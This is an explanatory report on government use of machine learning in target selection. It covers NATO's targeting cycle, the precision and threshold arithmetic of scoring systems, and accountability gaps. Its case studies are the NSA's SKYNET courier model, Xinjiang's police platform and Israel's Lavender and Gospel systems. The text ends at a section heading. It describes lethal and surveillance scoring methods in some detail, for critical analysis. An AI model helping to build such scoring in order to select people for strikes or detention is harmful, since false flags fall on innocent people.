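# How governments use AI to select targets: known cases and gaps in accountability

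## How governments choose targets and where machine learning enters

Target selection is how a government decides which person, group or site to act against, whether by air strike, arrest, deportation or wiretap. Armies, intelligence agencies, police forces and immigration authorities all select targets, and many now use machine learning for part of the work. Developers train machine learning software on examples, such as phone records, photographs or case files, instead of writing every rule by hand. The software finds patterns in these examples and applies them to new ones.

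Most of this software consists of decision-support systems, which detect, score or recommend while a person formally decides. Governments keep most of these systems secret. The public knows about them through leaked files, insiders, strike records, inquiries, audits and lawsuits, which often don't show how much a machine contributed to a particular decision.

Machine learning appeals to governments mainly because it can process large volumes of information. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired general Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that the military collected far more information about terrorist groups than its analysts could process, leaving much of it "on the floor".

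### One target, step by step

Armies usually describe target selection as a cycle. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of capabilities, the commander's decision, the mission, and assessment. Suppose a NATO force is at war with an armed group and wants to stop the group's supply of rockets, and one of the suppliers is a man who drives a van.

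Data collection begins before anyone has been identified as a possible target. Drones film the roads, and interception equipment records who phoned whom. Software might then flag a van because it stopped near a launch site, or flag the driver's phone because its calls resemble those of known members of an armed group. At this stage the driver is only a lead. Ranking leads so that analysts look at some before others is called intelligence prioritisation. It doesn't formally decide whom to attack, but in practice it narrows the set of people analysts consider. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) points out that software that ranks potential targets influences which ones its users see and concentrate on.

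An analyst who takes the lead seriously builds a file on who the driver is, where he is, what he does for the group and why that matters. The analyst's command then nominates him for the candidate target list, which holds unvalidated entries. Intelligence staff check the file for accuracy. A validation board, normally chaired by the commander and with a legal adviser present, decides whether the driver is a valid target and whether attacking him would serve the commander's objectives. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected sites, such as a hospital he might park beside.

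Next, specialists work out which weapon could be used and estimate how many bystanders it might kill or injure. The commander decides whether that harm would be excessive and, if not, puts the driver on a prioritised list, which in NATO practice amounts to an order to engage. A crew still has to find him again and confirm that he is the right man. Software can also help with this step. Blanchard and Bruun mention an Israeli tool, reportedly called "Where's Daddy?", that uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. After the strike, analysts assess the damage, count civilian casualties and recommend whether to strike again. If they record the dead man as a supplier, his phone records may later be used to train software to identify suppliers.

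The process is faster when an unexpected target appears. Staff then develop, validate and rank the target during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. The phases can also overlap or run in a different order. A fast campaign has the same phases, but the time people spend on each may change.

Police and immigration authorities rarely draw such a chart, yet their work has equivalent steps.

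| Step | Armed forces | Police | Immigration authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drone video, intercepted calls | Crime reports, stop records, camera footage | Visa files, border crossings, addresses |
| Detection or scoring | Software flags a van or a phone | Software matches a face or scores a person | Software ranks cases or likely addresses |
| Nomination | Analyst proposes a target | Officer proposes a suspect or a list entry | Officer refers a person for enforcement |
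| Checking | Validation board and legal adviser | Supervisor or prosecutor | Supervisor or agency lawyer |
| Approval | Commander | Senior officer, or a judge where the law requires a warrant | Agency official, in some cases a judge |
| Action | Strike or capture | Surveillance, search, arrest | Detention, deportation, refusal of entry |
| Review | Damage and casualty assessment | Trial, complaint, audit | Hearing or appeal |

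The differences are greatest in the lower rows of the table. A judge may have to approve a police search, and an arrested person is alive to dispute the evidence. The military organisation that carried out a strike often reviews it too. But civilian safeguards are weaker than the table suggests. Police can put someone on a watch list without asking a judge, and in the United States immigration officers, not judges, sign the administrative warrants for most immigration arrests.

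### Three kinds of system

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that the term covers so many military systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. For target selection, it helps to distinguish between systems that detect objects in images, systems that score people, and platforms that combine data and make recommendations.

An image detector finds objects in pictures. People mark each tank or launcher in thousands of images, and training adjusts the software until it can mark such objects in images it has never processed before. On a new drone video, it draws a box around an object and adds a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score. Maven, the US military programme that began in 2017, started with this kind of task. Face recognition is a related technique that compares one face with a store of others and returns the nearest matches. Clearview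 AI, which has offered its service to Ukraine, says it has 10 billion images, about 2 billion of them from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear.

Detectors fail when a scene differs too much from their training images, whether because of smoke, snow, camouflage or an unfamiliar make of civilian lorry. The size of the training set is a poor guide to how often this will happen. The South Korean maker of the Cheongeom anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 frames, which Wood and colleagues convert into less than ten hours of film. That conversion is a little unfair, because 800,000 chosen stills can show far more variety than ten hours of continuous footage. Still, the advertised number is of little use to a buyer without a test under the conditions in which soldiers will fire the missile.

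Some targeting software scores people using records about them. Developers train it on data about people whom an agency already believes to be members of a group, and it learns which features distinguish them from everyone else. It then gives each new person a risk score based on how closely their data resemble those of known targets. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Wood and colleagues, drawing mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe a database that combines phone and messaging patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a score for each person. Fighters in hiding move often, but so do families whose homes have been destroyed. Because the score measures resemblance, somebody still has to find out why a person's data resemble a target's.

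Platforms bring many sources together on one screen. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, takes in satellite, radar and ship-tracking data and social media posts, and runs detectors and text-analysis software over them. Users can set conditions for alerts and type questions in ordinary English. This description comes largely from the company's marketing, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat such marketing without scrutiny. Such platforms now include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), cites reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for the Maven programme, together with Anthropic's model Claude in the 2026 air campaign against Iran.

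Mistakes in a language model's summary are harder to find than mistakes in image detection. If a detector mislabels a bus, an analyst can check the label against the image. But to find a false sentence in a fluent summary of forty intelligence reports, the analyst has to go back to the reports, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

A single platform may use all these techniques, and much of what it does may involve no machine learning. Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, and the early ones followed rules that experts wrote by hand. MetaConstellation's alerts also follow rules that its users define. A news report that "AI" chose a target may therefore refer to a trained model, a hand-written filter or a searchable database, and these go wrong in different ways. People can usually find a bad rule by reading it, but even those who built a trained model may find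 it hard to work out why it gave a particular score.

### The line between decision support and autonomous weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system that only detects, scores or recommends targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon. Some autonomous weapons let an operator watch and halt the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as many guided missiles, engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected.

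An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas Blanchard and Bruun note that the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This is the main argument for regarding decision support as the safer technology, and it is a good one as long as the person has the time, information and authority to disagree. Without these, the person is less able to stop an error, and the risk from decision support becomes more like that from an autonomous weapon.

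The same machine can also fall into either category, depending on its setting and the orders governing its use rather than on its hardware. The operator of the American Patriot air-defence system decides whether to fire in manual mode, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages the selected target on its own.

Another weakness of the US definitions is how they treat target selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on who selects the target, but finds it unclear how broadly the Pentagon reads the phrase "specific target groups". Under the plain wording, an operator who approves a name proposed by software has selected a target, however brief the review. The directive also covers only weapons, so software that only compiles a target list falls outside it. This may change, because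 a presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the kill chain, the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

### Precision and the threshold

Scores become lists through a threshold, the score above which a person or site goes on the list. Three numbers describe how good the list is. The catch rate is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged people or sites that really are targets:

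precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + wrong flags)

The number of correct flags equals the number of real targets multiplied by the catch rate, and the number of wrong flags equals the number of non-targets multiplied by the false alarm rate.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people with 100 real targets, a system that catches 90% of the targets and has a false alarm rate of 0.1% correctly flags 90 people. It also wrongly flags about 1,000 of the other 999,900. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real targets, is therefore 90 ÷ 1,090, or about 8%. Precision is this low because targets are so rare that even a 0.1% false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than there are targets. Yet an official could truthfully say that the system classifies 99.9% of the population correctly, because it correctly leaves nearly everyone unflagged.

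Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Targets flagged | Targets missed | Non-targets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 99 | 1 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
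| High | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 40 | about 100 | about 38% |

Choosing a row means deciding how many innocent people to put at risk for each additional target. No row is technically correct, so the decision belongs to a commander or a minister, even when an engineer types in the number. An agency can also make this choice by default when it demands a certain number of names. If a population contains 100 real targets and the agency insists on a list of 1,000, at least 900 entries must be wrong, whatever software it uses.

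Precision also depends on whom the system examines, so a figure from one population is a poor guide to another. If the same software, with the same error rates, examined 10,000 people of whom 1,000 were real targets, it would flag 900 correctly and 9 wrongly, a precision of 99%. This is the argument for scoring only people against whom other evidence already exists. The real gain would be smaller, because innocent people already under suspicion tend to share features with real targets and so are wrongly flagged more often than the general public.

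Human checking can partly correct a poor list. If reviewers of the original 1,090 names removed nine in ten of the wrong ones and kept every right one, about 190 names would remain, and slightly more than half would still be wrong. Whether reviewers do that well depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

These calculations depend on knowing who the real targets are. In a war or a gang investigation, the agency usually determines this from its own files. It also decides whether a group's cook, paymaster or van driver counts as a member. A broader definition of membership raises the measured precision even if the software and the people on the list stay the same.

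### The legal rules

Three rules of the law of war bear most directly on target selection in armed conflict. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. It protects civilian objects, and it protects civilians except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm attackers expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit the harm, and call off an attack that turns out to break either of the other two rules.

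Even when a name is already on a target list, NATO requires a separate legal assessment before any engagement, and asks for "reasonable certainty" that the target is a valid military objective. A list with a precision of 8%, or even 38%, cannot provide that certainty by itself, so analysts can use it only to decide where to start looking.

States disagree about what to do when doubt remains. Under NATO's text, an object with a normally civilian use, such as a house, is presumed not to be serving the enemy if there is doubt. The United States entered a reservation in 2021 denying that customary law contains any such presumption for persons or objects. The Pentagon's revised law-of-war manual of 2023 nevertheless tells commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates otherwise. Which precautions are feasible depends on circumstances, but Human Rights Watch argues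 that an army that adopts AI to strike faster cannot then plead lack of time for checking. The argument is persuasive, but the organisation campaigns for a moratorium on AI as a basis for targeting decisions, and armies that value speed have good reason to resist the argument.

Suspected criminals come under different rules. The state needs legal grounds to arrest them, and it must tell them the reasons and bring them promptly before a judge. It must then prove their guilt at a fair trial where they can answer the evidence. Its officers may intentionally kill only when there is no other way to protect life. People facing deportation generally have fewer rights, mainly to argue against their removal and have an authority review their case, and governments can restrict even these on national security grounds. What the state may do to the van driver therefore depends on which category he falls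 into. A commander may lawfully have him killed without a trial if he belongs to an enemy force, but if he is a smuggler in peacetime, the same score could at most help to justify an investigation.

### Four elements of accountability

Whichever rules apply, accountability for a decision has four elements. Traceability means that it is possible to find out afterwards whether and how a system shaped the decision. Answerability means that someone has to explain the decision to a body that can question them. Liability means that a person or a state faces legal or disciplinary consequences. Redress means that the person harmed can learn of the decision, contest it and obtain a remedy. An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and at least one of these elements is missing.

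Suppose the van driver turns out to have been delivering bread. Tracing how he was selected would require a record of his score, that day's threshold, the software version and what the analyst's screen showed. NATO already tells its staffs to keep formal records of targeting decisions and the advice behind them, especially when they validate targets and when the commander approves them. But the minutes of the board meeting may record only that the board validated the target, and not the ranking that brought this man to its attention instead of ten thousand others. Human Rights Watch lists further obstacles: models whose workings nobody can interpret, missing information about the input data, trade secrets, security classification, and staff who lack the time or training to document what they did.

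Answerability would require the commander, and perhaps the supplier, to face questions from a court, a parliament or an independent inspector with access to those records. Liability is harder to establish because so many people are involved in the work. Under NATO doctrine, people at every level bear responsibility, and those who carry out an attack are judged on the facts available to them and those they should reasonably have obtained. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how much a crew or a commander should reasonably have found out about a score.

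Redress is the element that secrecy can most easily block. The baker's family may know that a missile hit the van, but they cannot argue that software flagged the wrong man unless someone tells them it had flagged his phone. A person whom police repeatedly stop because of a hidden score faces a similar problem, although he can still go to court if he learns about the score.

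## Leaked files from the NSA and the Xinjiang police

People rarely find out that they are on a secret list unless somebody leaks a file. Two leaks show in unusual detail how governments pick individuals out of whole populations. One is a set of slides about a programme named SKYNET from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The other is a set of official Chinese bulletins about a police platform in Xinjiang, the western region that is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people.

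### How SKYNET looked for couriers

Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave the SKYNET slides to journalists, and The Intercept (2015) published them. In 2012 the NSA wanted to find the couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The CIA had already tracked Osama bin Laden to his hiding place in Pakistan with the help of a courier's calling patterns.

The NSA's *SKYNET*, a slide deck from June 2012, describes a search for phones whose users behave like couriers, even if they have never called one. This differs from the common method of finding a suspect's associates by following calls outwards from a known phone. The agency scanned about 55 million "selectors", or phone identities, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. It used metadata, the records of which phone contacted which, when and from where, and not the content of calls. Software turned each phone's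 records into 80 features covering its user's daily routine, contacts and travel. One informative feature was the number of cell towers a phone had used, because the known couriers travelled more than most people.

A second slide deck about SKYNET, which The Intercept released on the same day, shows that analysts also looked for phones that only received calls, changed SIM cards often or were frequently switched off, and for overnight trips and visits to airports. Some of this behaviour can be innocent, since lorry drivers make overnight trips and people short of credit may only take calls. Analysts could also search for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Lahore and back in the past month. These are ordinary database searches, so SKYNET combined hand-written queries with trained models.

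### A test with seven couriers

The NSA had phone identities for only seven known couriers. Its first method averaged their features and ranked other phones by how close they were to that average. To catch half the couriers this way, analysts had to accept a 20% false alarm rate, which would have wrongly flagged 11 million of the 55 million phones.

They then tried a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts phones with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than a certain number of towers. The training process picks the questions and builds each tree from a different random part of the data so that the trees make different mistakes. The share of trees that classify a phone as a courier's can serve as its score.

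Analysts tested the forest by leaving out one of the seven couriers at a time, training it on the other six and a sample of ordinary phones, and checking how highly it scored the courier left out. They measured false alarms on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, assuming that none belonged to a courier. With the threshold low enough to catch half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18% of the random phones.

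To get more training examples, the analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The false alarm rate fell to 0.008%, but this figure rests on very few cases, since 0.008% of 100,000 phones is eight and half of seven couriers is three or four. Because the examples were chosen by their travel, the forest partly learned what analysts already believed about couriers. Another of the NSA's measures, which reflects how highly the left-out couriers ranked, got slightly worse.

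### The error rates across 55 million phones

The table applies both rates to all 55 million phones. The last column gives the precision, which is the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers. The NSA did not know how many couriers there were, so this column assumes, purely for illustration, that 100 of the phones belonged to couriers and that the random forest flagged 50 of them.

| Training examples | False alarm rate | Wrong flags | Precision with 100 couriers |
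|---|---|---|---|
| Known couriers only | 0.18% | 99,000 | about 0.05% |
| Known couriers plus numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | about 1% |

Even with 1,000 couriers in the population, only about 10% of the people flagged at the lower rate would be couriers. *Forecasting in the light of Big Data* (2017) points out that a false alarm rate of 0.008% would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. But a false alarm here puts an innocent person under suspicion of terrorism, which is more serious than hiding an email. The same problem arises in other mass screening. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) criticises the EU's Court of Justice for allowing automated screening of air passengers, with human checks as a safeguard, without addressing the number of false alarms such screening must produce.

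The figure of 99,000 became well known after Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) and other news reports repeated it. It comes from applying one test result to the whole country, not from counting people the NSA put on a list. The slides don't show that the agency ever flagged every phone above that threshold. They describe the 500 highest-scoring phones, a far stricter cutoff that would produce at most 500 wrong flags.

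Those 500 phones were the NSA's main evidence that SKYNET worked outside the test. The agency was already monitoring 21 of them, and would have expected fewer than one in a random sample of 500. The score therefore picked up something the NSA cared about, but the comparison measures agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, not whether those suspicions were right. Although SKYNET was meant to find al-Qaeda couriers, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's spy agency and somebody identified only as "Sikh Extremist", according to The Intercept.

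### The journalist on the slide

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide ranks him first only among those phones, but some later accounts, including *Forecasting in the light of Big Data*, describe him as the most likely courier of all.

Zaidan had interviewed bin Laden and reported on the Taliban and al-Qaeda for years, so his work involved some of the same journeys and contacts as a courier's. The slide labels him a member of both al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and notes that he works for Al Jazeera. He "absolutely" denied belonging to al-Qaeda. The slide also gives his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, which, as The Intercept noted, suggests that officials had a file on him before SKYNET scored his phone.

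The software therefore probably didn't create the suspicion. But the analysts used his high score to demonstrate that SKYNET worked, which may be worse in one respect. If the earlier file was wrong, they were counting a false alarm as a success. The NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence declined to explain why he was on the watch list, and the NSA would not answer questions about how it used SKYNET's results.

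### Critics, replies and the question of strikes

Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, made the best-known criticism in 2016. In remarks quoted by Nextgov, he dismissed the NSA's accuracy figures as worthless if the agency had tested the model on its training records. The slides show that analysts left each courier out of training before scoring that courier, so his objection does not apply to them. The slides are less clear about the ordinary phones, mentioning 100,000 random phones in connection with both training and testing. If these were the same phones, the real false alarm rate would probably be higher.

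Ball's milder assessment, given to SC Magazine, is more convincing. Ball called random forests a good method but considered the NSA's training data too small and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate. The seven couriers were people the agency had managed to identify. Couriers who were better at hiding may have used their phones differently, or not at all, and no test on the seven could measure how many such couriers the model would miss.

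Others replied that the critics had assumed too much about how the NSA used the score. Jim Treinen, a security executive whom SC Magazine also interviewed, expected that the algorithm only advised human analysts, "or at least I would hope so". Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considered it likely that metadata analysis was one of several sources behind a strike. These were outsiders' guesses, but the second deck partly supports them. One of its slides shows a "human in the loop" who evaluates travel reports and sets priorities, though this person is prioritising intelligence rather than deciding whether to attack.

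No slide shows that a SKYNET score led to a strike. Michael Hayden, who had directed both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", so phone records clearly mattered in some strikes, but that doesn't establish that SKYNET scores did. *The Techno-Legal Co-production of Terrorist Suspects* (Anwar and Klonowska, 2025) states that some people on the SKYNET list faced drone attacks, but its main source is The Intercept's report and the leaked slides, which document no such case.

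Even an advisory score could do harm. Just Security notes that belonging to a suspect network doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target, because that depends largely on what the person has done. Scores like those from SKYNET and Lavender, the later Israeli system, measure resemblance instead. If commanders relied heavily on such scores, they could gradually come to attack people for whom they resemble rather than for what they have done.

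### Flags in Xinjiang

The SKYNET slides describe the software in detail but not what happened to the people it flagged. The Xinjiang files mostly cover what happened to people and give little detail about the software. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects data about the region's residents and sends police the names of people to investigate. A topic page titled *Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP)* lists the platform's data sources, which include checkpoints, cameras with face recognition, spyware on phones and parcel deliveries. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published four internal bulletins about the platform as part of the China Cables leak. All four date from June 2017, when the authorities were filling a new network of internment camps.

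The bulletins report the results of searches. In *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017), the regional Communist Party command listed 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had obtained foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. It told local officials to deport those who had given up their Chinese citizenship and for whom terrorism could not be ruled out, and to send those who still held it to "concentrated education and training". *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) concerns at least 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times.

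The largest search covered Kuai Ya, a file-sharing app that the authorities associated with extremist videos. According to *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), the platform found 1,869,310 Uyghur users and narrowed them to 40,557 with "harmful tags". Some tags referred to conduct, such as preaching without state approval, and others to relationships, such as a connection to an unapproved imam or to someone who had stayed abroad for a long time. Repeatedly closing accounts was the subject of the 21 June bulletin and had become a tag by 29 June.

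Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) adds evidence from the mobile app that officers used to communicate with the platform. The organisation obtained a copy in early 2018 and reverse-engineered it. It found that the system flagged people who used a phone registered to someone else, used unusually large amounts of electricity or left their home area without permission. The app shows what officers had to check and report, but less about the calculations on the platform's central computers.

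### One week in June 2017

*Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives figures linking these flags to detention. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent local authorities in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons".

| Outcome in the bulletin | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 23% |
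| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" was the official term for the camps. Only 706 people went into criminal detention, which at least in theory required evidence of a crime. Officials sent about 22 times as many people to the camps.

The bulletin doesn't support counting the 706 as the correct flags and calculating a precision of 3%, because criminal detention isn't proof of guilt and nobody checked the other 23,706 names against an independent standard. The table also has no row for people whom officials investigated and cleared, though some of the 419 may belong in one. Clearing someone was difficult. Under Bulletin No. 20, officials had to send people for "concentrated training" whenever they could not eliminate suspicion. A person therefore had to prove innocence to avoid a camp, and the table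 had no clear place for false alarms.

Even obvious data errors could count against people. Officials who followed up the 24,412 names reported that some people had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some people had died but others were still using their documents. The party command responded by calling people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordering officials to pursue them.

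### Rules or machine learning

The leaked files give only limited support for describing the Xinjiang platform as AI, as news reports often do, or as a predictive-policing program, as ICIJ has done. The searches in the bulletins follow conditions that an official could write on a sheet of paper, such as using a certain app and having a certain tag. According to Bulletin No. 14, "weights" determine how severely officials should treat a person, and several tags or membership of a "gang" raise the risk level. But officials can set such weights by hand, and no bulletin mentions training a model on past cases.

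Machine learning helped collect the data, because the cameras' face recognition depends on it. It remains unproven whether a trained model also chose whom to flag, but the answer made little practical difference to the people in the camps. Simple rules were enough to put more than 15,000 people in camps in a week, because the platform could apply them to everyone and the police acted on most of the results.

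A later leak, a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures in Bulletin No. 14, gives reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch analysed the list in 2020 and concluded that most of the detainees had come under suspicion for lawful, non-violent behaviour. One woman was listed because of calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's. The list includes only detainees, so it can't show how many flagged people the police did not detain.

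In 2023 the organisation reported on another police tool, which compared files on phones in the regional capital, Urumqi, with a master list of about 50,000 files that police considered violent or terrorist. More than half of the matching files were ordinary Islamic religious material. Matching files this way also required no machine learning, and the records came from 2017 and 2018. The published technical evidence about the platform dates mainly from 2017 to 2019, so it is a poor guide to what Xinjiang's police use in 2026.

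### Leaked files as evidence

If leaked files are real, they are most reliable about what a system's builders and users intended, because these people were writing for colleagues who had to understand them. The Chinese embassy in London called the China Cables fabricated, and the Chinese government has described the camps as vocational training centres that prevented terrorism. But ICIJ quotes James Mulvenon, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese documents, who found that the cables matched every official template he had seen. The bulletins' complaints about dead people's identity cards also count in favour of authenticity, since a forger would have had little reason to invent them.

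Internal figures need more caution. In the English translation of Bulletin No. 14, the four prefecture totals add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The mistake may be in the original or the translation, and it is too small to change the overall picture. The SKYNET slides have a different weakness, as they come from a team presenting its own experiment. They are also from 2012, and Anwar and Klonowska found almost no credible information about the programme after 2016, not even whether it still existed.

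The files also differ in how much accountability they made possible. The bulletins carry handwritten orders from Zhu Hailun, then one of Xinjiang's most senior security officials, so part of the chain of command can be traced to a named person. The United States imposed sanctions on Zhu in 2020, but sanctions are a limited form of liability and gave the detainees no way to contest their cases. Local officials had to report their results to the party within days, but not to a court.

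Zaidan sued the US government in 2017, arguing that because SKYNET had identified him as a potential terrorist, he must also be on the list of people whom the United States was prepared to kill. The government objected to his using a purportedly classified document that anyone could read online. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that objection in 2018 but still dismissed his claims. The court regarded his place on a kill list as "mere speculation" because he had not named anyone on the SKYNET list whom the United States had attacked or tried to attack.

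His fellow plaintiff, the American journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem, had survived five air attacks in Syria within three months but had no document with his name on it. The district court let part of his case continue, but an appeals court dismissed it in 2021 because nothing established that the missiles were American or that anyone had aimed them at him (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*).

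## Testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described bombing people in Gaza whom software had selected, but few documents about the software have become public. The leaked NSA slides, by contrast, describe a scoring system in detail but no strike that followed from a score.

Most of this testimony appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israel-based online magazine, and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. *'A mass assassination factory'* (+972 Magazine, November 2023) drew on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, April 2024) drew on interviews with six intelligence officers who had all served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. The publications withheld the sources' names, so readers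 can't tell whether anyone was interviewed for both articles.

### From a score to a house

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out buildings. According to +972 Magazine, it processes more data than tens of thousands of intelligence officers could and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A former officer said a person looks over all targets before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the army's AI-based target unit generated 100 new targets a day in its 2021 operation in Gaza, whereas the army had sometimes produced 50 in a year. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in 2014. Nobody has published how many of the 15,000 came from the Gospel.

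The six officers said that Lavender picks out people by giving almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people a risk score from 1 to 100, based on how closely they resemble known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. A book by the then commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. Four of the six told Abraham that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, most of them junior.

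"Where's Daddy?", one of several tracking programs, alerts an officer when a chosen person enters his family home. No source describes it as learning from examples. Such an alert needs only a phone's location and a simple rule, so the program may not use AI.

Officers copied names from Lavender into the tracking programs. Other software had already linked each person to a house. When an alert came, an officer marked the house for bombing. One source added about 1,200 people to the tracking system in one day, without orders, because the number of attacks was falling. The officers do not describe copying names between Lavender and the Gospel, though both systems could lead the army to the same family home.

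### Twenty seconds per name

The officers said that Lavender was used only as an aid for about the first two weeks of the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system had correctly identified 90% as affiliated with Hamas. Because of this result, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence or asking why the system had chosen someone.

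For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, often needing only to hear a voice. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or about five working weeks.

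The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work and leaves out a separate check on how many civilians a strike might kill, so it does not measure how long the army spent on each attack. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or another man. Checking for a male voice on the line would not reveal any of these errors, regardless of how long the check took. Controlled experiments would be needed to test whether officers would have overruled Lavender more often with more time.

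Some officers accepted this way of working. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another source thought verifying junior militants was a waste of staff time and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong people.

### What a 10% error rate implies

If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. The table shows how this number changes under other assumptions. The second row assumes a sample of 300 names and accounts only for random sampling error. The third row uses invented figures to show the effect of lowering the threshold.

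| Assumption | Wrong names among 37,000 |
|---|---|
| The 10% rate holds for the whole list | 3,700 |
| The same, with a 95% margin for a sample of 300 | about 2,400 to 5,000 |
| The 10% rate holds for 27,000 names, and a lower threshold adds 10,000 of which 40% are wrong | 6,700 |

The score threshold for targeting people changed over time. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores, under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. The figure of 37,000 was a peak that depended on where the army set the threshold. A lower threshold normally lets in a larger share of mistakes, so a sample from a stricter list would understate the error rate of a longer one.

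The result also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, labelled as Hamas operatives. If the checkers used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. They may also have rejected real militants because their files held too little information. The sample couldn't account for phones that changed hands after the check. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools that the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

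If 10% of the names were wrong, Lavender's precision would be 90%. Its false alarm rate, the share of non-militants wrongly named, would be about 0.16%, or 3,700 of Gaza's roughly 2.26 million non-militants. That is close to the 0.18% that the NSA measured for its first SKYNET forest. Lavender's precision would still be far higher than SKYNET's, because militants were much more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

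None of these figures is a number of deaths, because nobody outside the army knows how many people on the list it attacked.

### How many civilians the army allowed itself to kill

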